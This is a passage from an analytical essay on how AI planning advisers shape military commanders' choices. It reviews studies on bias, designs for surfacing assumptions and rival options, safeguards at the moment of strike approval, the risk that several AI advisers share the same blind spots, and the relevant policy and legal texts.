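BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) found that plain advice helped with most of the biases. In one problem, people imagined they had paid for a hotel meeting room and then learned of a better one that was free. Without AI, they were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room if the non-refundable payment was large rather than small. With advice, the gap was 16 points. In another problem, a taxi driver takes the statistically better route and gets stuck in traffic. This bad luck raised the share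 of people who would switch to the worse route by 32 points without AI and by 10 points with advice. The reflective version reduced this error significantly less than the version that gave advice.

The decoy effect, by contrast, was larger among people who received advice. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive one that included the print edition. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the higher price. BIT found that the AI could correctly identify the decoy, warn that it pushed people towards the more expensive subscription, and then recommend that subscription because it was better "based on a direct comparison", which was the comparison the decoy was meant to prompt.

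The result calls for caution because people without AI showed no decoy effect, contrary to earlier studies, and 30% to 35% of participants dropped out of the two groups that had to engage with the AI, compared with 6% of the group without it. Still, a commander can't assume that an adviser that can name a bias will also neutralise it. The help also didn't last. When participants later faced similar problems without AI, the groups didn't differ in the decoy effect or in the effect of money already spent.

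### Bringing premises and rival options into view

An adviser could also make people agree on a plan's assumptions. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that lists each premise that justifies an action and marks it as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The system blocks the action while any premise the action depends on is unsettled, unless the expert overrides the block and the system logs the risk. In the paper's example, a physics teacher is about to move a pupil on to harder material because the pupil scores 85% in drills, although he can't explain the principle. The contested premise is that a good drill score means the pupil understands.

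In the port example, Plan B assumes that the food has to come through the main port. If the system marked this assumption as unsettled, somebody would have to ask higher headquarters about it before the general could approve the plan. But software that treats reopening the port as the task may never present this as an assumption. Even if it did, a captured staff would confirm it with one click, making it look as though someone had examined it. Jain and colleagues offer testable predictions but no results.

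Atkinson (2026), in *Decision-Forcing Under Generative Coherence*, presented a stricter design at a NATO research meeting in March. It is a planning game in which the AI describes the situation and the consequences of each decision but may not recommend actions, rank options or assert authority. Players must commit to their decisions and can't replay a round. Atkinson worries that a fluent story makes people stop looking too soon. In the only trial reported, three groups of students ran an imaginary business over five weekly rounds and said they had learned "a little". There was no comparison group, because all of them played the game. The AI also keeps a good deal of influence even though it can't rank options, because it still chooses which consequences to describe.

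A simpler rule would require advisers to present alternatives. Talbert argues that military doctrine should specify when a system must present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if this slows decisions. Software could easily comply, but it could do so without offering a real alternative, by adding a twelfth way to attack the headland or straw men of the kind Kissinger complained about. A stronger version would require at least one option that serves the purpose of the order without carrying out the task as worded, such as landing the food somewhere else. After fifty briefings, though, the general might well skip the slide that presents it.

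### At the moment of approval

Talbert also proposes three safeguards for the last step before a strike. They suit targeting better than planning.

If one person finds a target and another authorises the strike, the second person can assess the target afresh. US practice for targets that appear at short notice already mostly works this way. Separating the roles takes more people and adds delay, and Talbert suggests that small units could use a brief break or a second check instead. The separation does little against capture if both people see the same screen.

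Hiding the system's confidence score until an analyst has recorded an initial judgement stops the score from anchoring that judgement, and adds only a small delay. But the analyst has already seen the system's recommendation, so this only partly puts human judgement first. It also doesn't add any options for the analyst to consider.

Talbert's third safeguard requires the decision-maker to explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment, and to hold off on the strike if they can't do so plainly. Such a sentence may not reveal much. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, participants also wrote out their reasons, and independent coders rated these about as highly when the AI had misled people as when it had been right. A captured general could write an excellent sentence about why Plan B reopens the port fastest. A sentence saying what the operation is for, without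 using the word "port", would take more thought, at least the first few times.

Talbert acknowledges that "ritualized compliance" can reduce all of these measures to formalities, and points to incentives and interface design. If questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will approve. Easy access to the source data also matters. In a training exercise Talbert took part in, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a man who left by a side exit with his head down. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk.

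Forced pauses are even easier to introduce. Researchers have made people wait 30 seconds for an AI's answer, or ask for it explicitly. Miller reports that such measures slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance, and that participants liked them least. A pause gives people time but nothing new to think about. A commander could spend ten minutes of a pause discussing the purpose of the operation with the slides switched off.

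Annett and Giordano propose SYNTHComm (synthesized command and control), a model for the whole chain of command. They would adjust the machine's autonomy to the risk, require human checkpoints when an operation reaches set levels of escalation, and keep logs that others can audit. In the port example, a checkpoint tied to escalation would probably come just before the air strikes, days after the staff had settled the mission. Adding a checkpoint when the commander approves the restated mission would take little effort and address the framing directly. The essay reports no trial of the model.

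### Arguing with people, and with several machines

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy" as a remedy for leaders who hear only one view. Officials with different positions argue their cases before the president, and a neutral manager keeps the contest fair. George set demanding conditions. No side may have a large advantage in power, information, analytical staff or bargaining skill, the president has to take part, and there has to be time for debate. The manager should strengthen weak advocates and bring in new ones if nobody is speaking for an unpopular option.

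An AI adviser upsets this balance if only one side has it, or if every side has the same one. It could also help restore the balance. A junior officer who favours the fishing harbour could use an adviser to work out barge loads and road capacity overnight, and arrive with a case as detailed as Plan B's. The main requirements are a half-day of senior officers' time and the extra planners.

Advocacy becomes a formality when nobody means it. James Thomson, who had worked in the Johnson administration, wrote in 1968 that officials had encouraged George Ball, the under secretary of state, to act as the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. Ball felt he had done his duty, the others felt they had listened to both sides, and the policy stayed the same. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, sincere dissent stimulated more and better thinking than a devil's advocate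 did. This is a reason for caution about telling software to argue the other side, because however many counterarguments it produces, everyone in the room will know that nobody holds the view.

Several AI advisers could help more directly, by finding options that one would miss. As with the three headquarters reviewing one operation, they help less if they tend to miss the same options. If each of three advisers has a 30% chance of missing the best option, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7% if their omissions are independent. That chance may stay at 30% if all three run on the same model under different names, and the second and third would then add only the appearance of agreement.

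Real advisers probably fall between these extremes. As a rough model, suppose that in a share *s* of cases the three advisers behave like a single adviser, and in the rest they are independent. All three then miss the best option with probability 0.30*s* + 0.027(1 − *s*).

| Share of cases in which the advisers behave as one | Chance that all three miss the best option |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 9.5% |
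| 50% | 16.4% |
| 100% | 30% |

Even a modest overlap removes much of the benefit. With 25% overlap, three advisers do slightly worse than two fully independent ones (9%). Buying from three companies doesn't guarantee independence, since their models are trained on much of the same text and may tend to give the same answer, as with metaphors for time. A human planner who has never used the adviser may be a better second source than another model, even if the planner misses the best option just as often.

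Consulting more advisers also adds social pressure. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) treats the pull to conform to several AI systems as something to weigh against any gain in accuracy. If three advisers all recommend Plan B, an officer who doubts it will look stubborn. Someone also has to merge the advisers' lists. If another AI system does that and passes on only the three highest-ranked plans, it can still leave out the fishing harbour that one adviser found.

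### When there is no time

A missile-defence crew may have only seconds to act, so a 30-second pause could take all the time they have. Talbert accepts that some safeguards must be relaxed in such cases, because a machine may have to react faster than any person can. Human judgement then has to come earlier. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, argues that commanders should set strict confidence thresholds, stress-test the algorithms and install automatic circuit-breakers before the fight begins. The commander can use human-first order then, by deciding what the system may shoot at before seeing the supplier's default settings. However, a poor choice made in advance will apply to every engagement until someone revisits it.

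Few decisions about courses of action are that urgent. In the port example, having three officers write for an hour, running the adviser again with a reworded mission and debating for half a day would together take less than one of the ten days. A commander can ask what would happen if the decision came an hour later. People would die if the decision concerned an incoming missile, but the delay would probably have no effect on a list of buildings to strike next week. Much of the hurry in headquarters comes from goals and timetables that people set themselves, and Talbert warns that arguments for speed always win "when every metric rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation".

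### What the rules require

Military policy covers the final decision more than the options that precede it. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it applies to weapons, not planning software. Talbert complains that policy requires a human in the loop without specifying what that person must do when decisions have to be made quickly.

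Two international texts address automation bias but not option filtering. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, says that states should train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and to mitigate the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is, and its article on human oversight names automation bias, but the act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

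A few rules come closer to protecting how options are formed. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise covers advice, although a person who merely passes on an AI system's briefing might satisfy it. The laws of war go further in one respect. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who can choose between several targets for a similar military advantage must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. An attacker cannot follow this rule unless somebody has compared the alternatives. But the rule binds only states that have joined the protocol, which the United States has not, and it does not specify who draws up the list of targets.

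The US Army's design methodology, set out in a 2015 manual, also includes a procedure for framing problems. Planners frame the operational environment and the problem before they develop an approach, and reframe both when events no longer fit. A staff that followed this procedure might well frame the problem as "get the food in". But the manual predates language models, so it doesn't specify that people must do the framing before software does.

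None of these texts requires a commander to have a problem statement or a set of options that people wrote without the adviser. A short rule could require named officers to write down the mission and at least two ways of carrying it out before anyone queries the software. An inspector could quickly check the timestamps, but they would show only that the officers had written something first.
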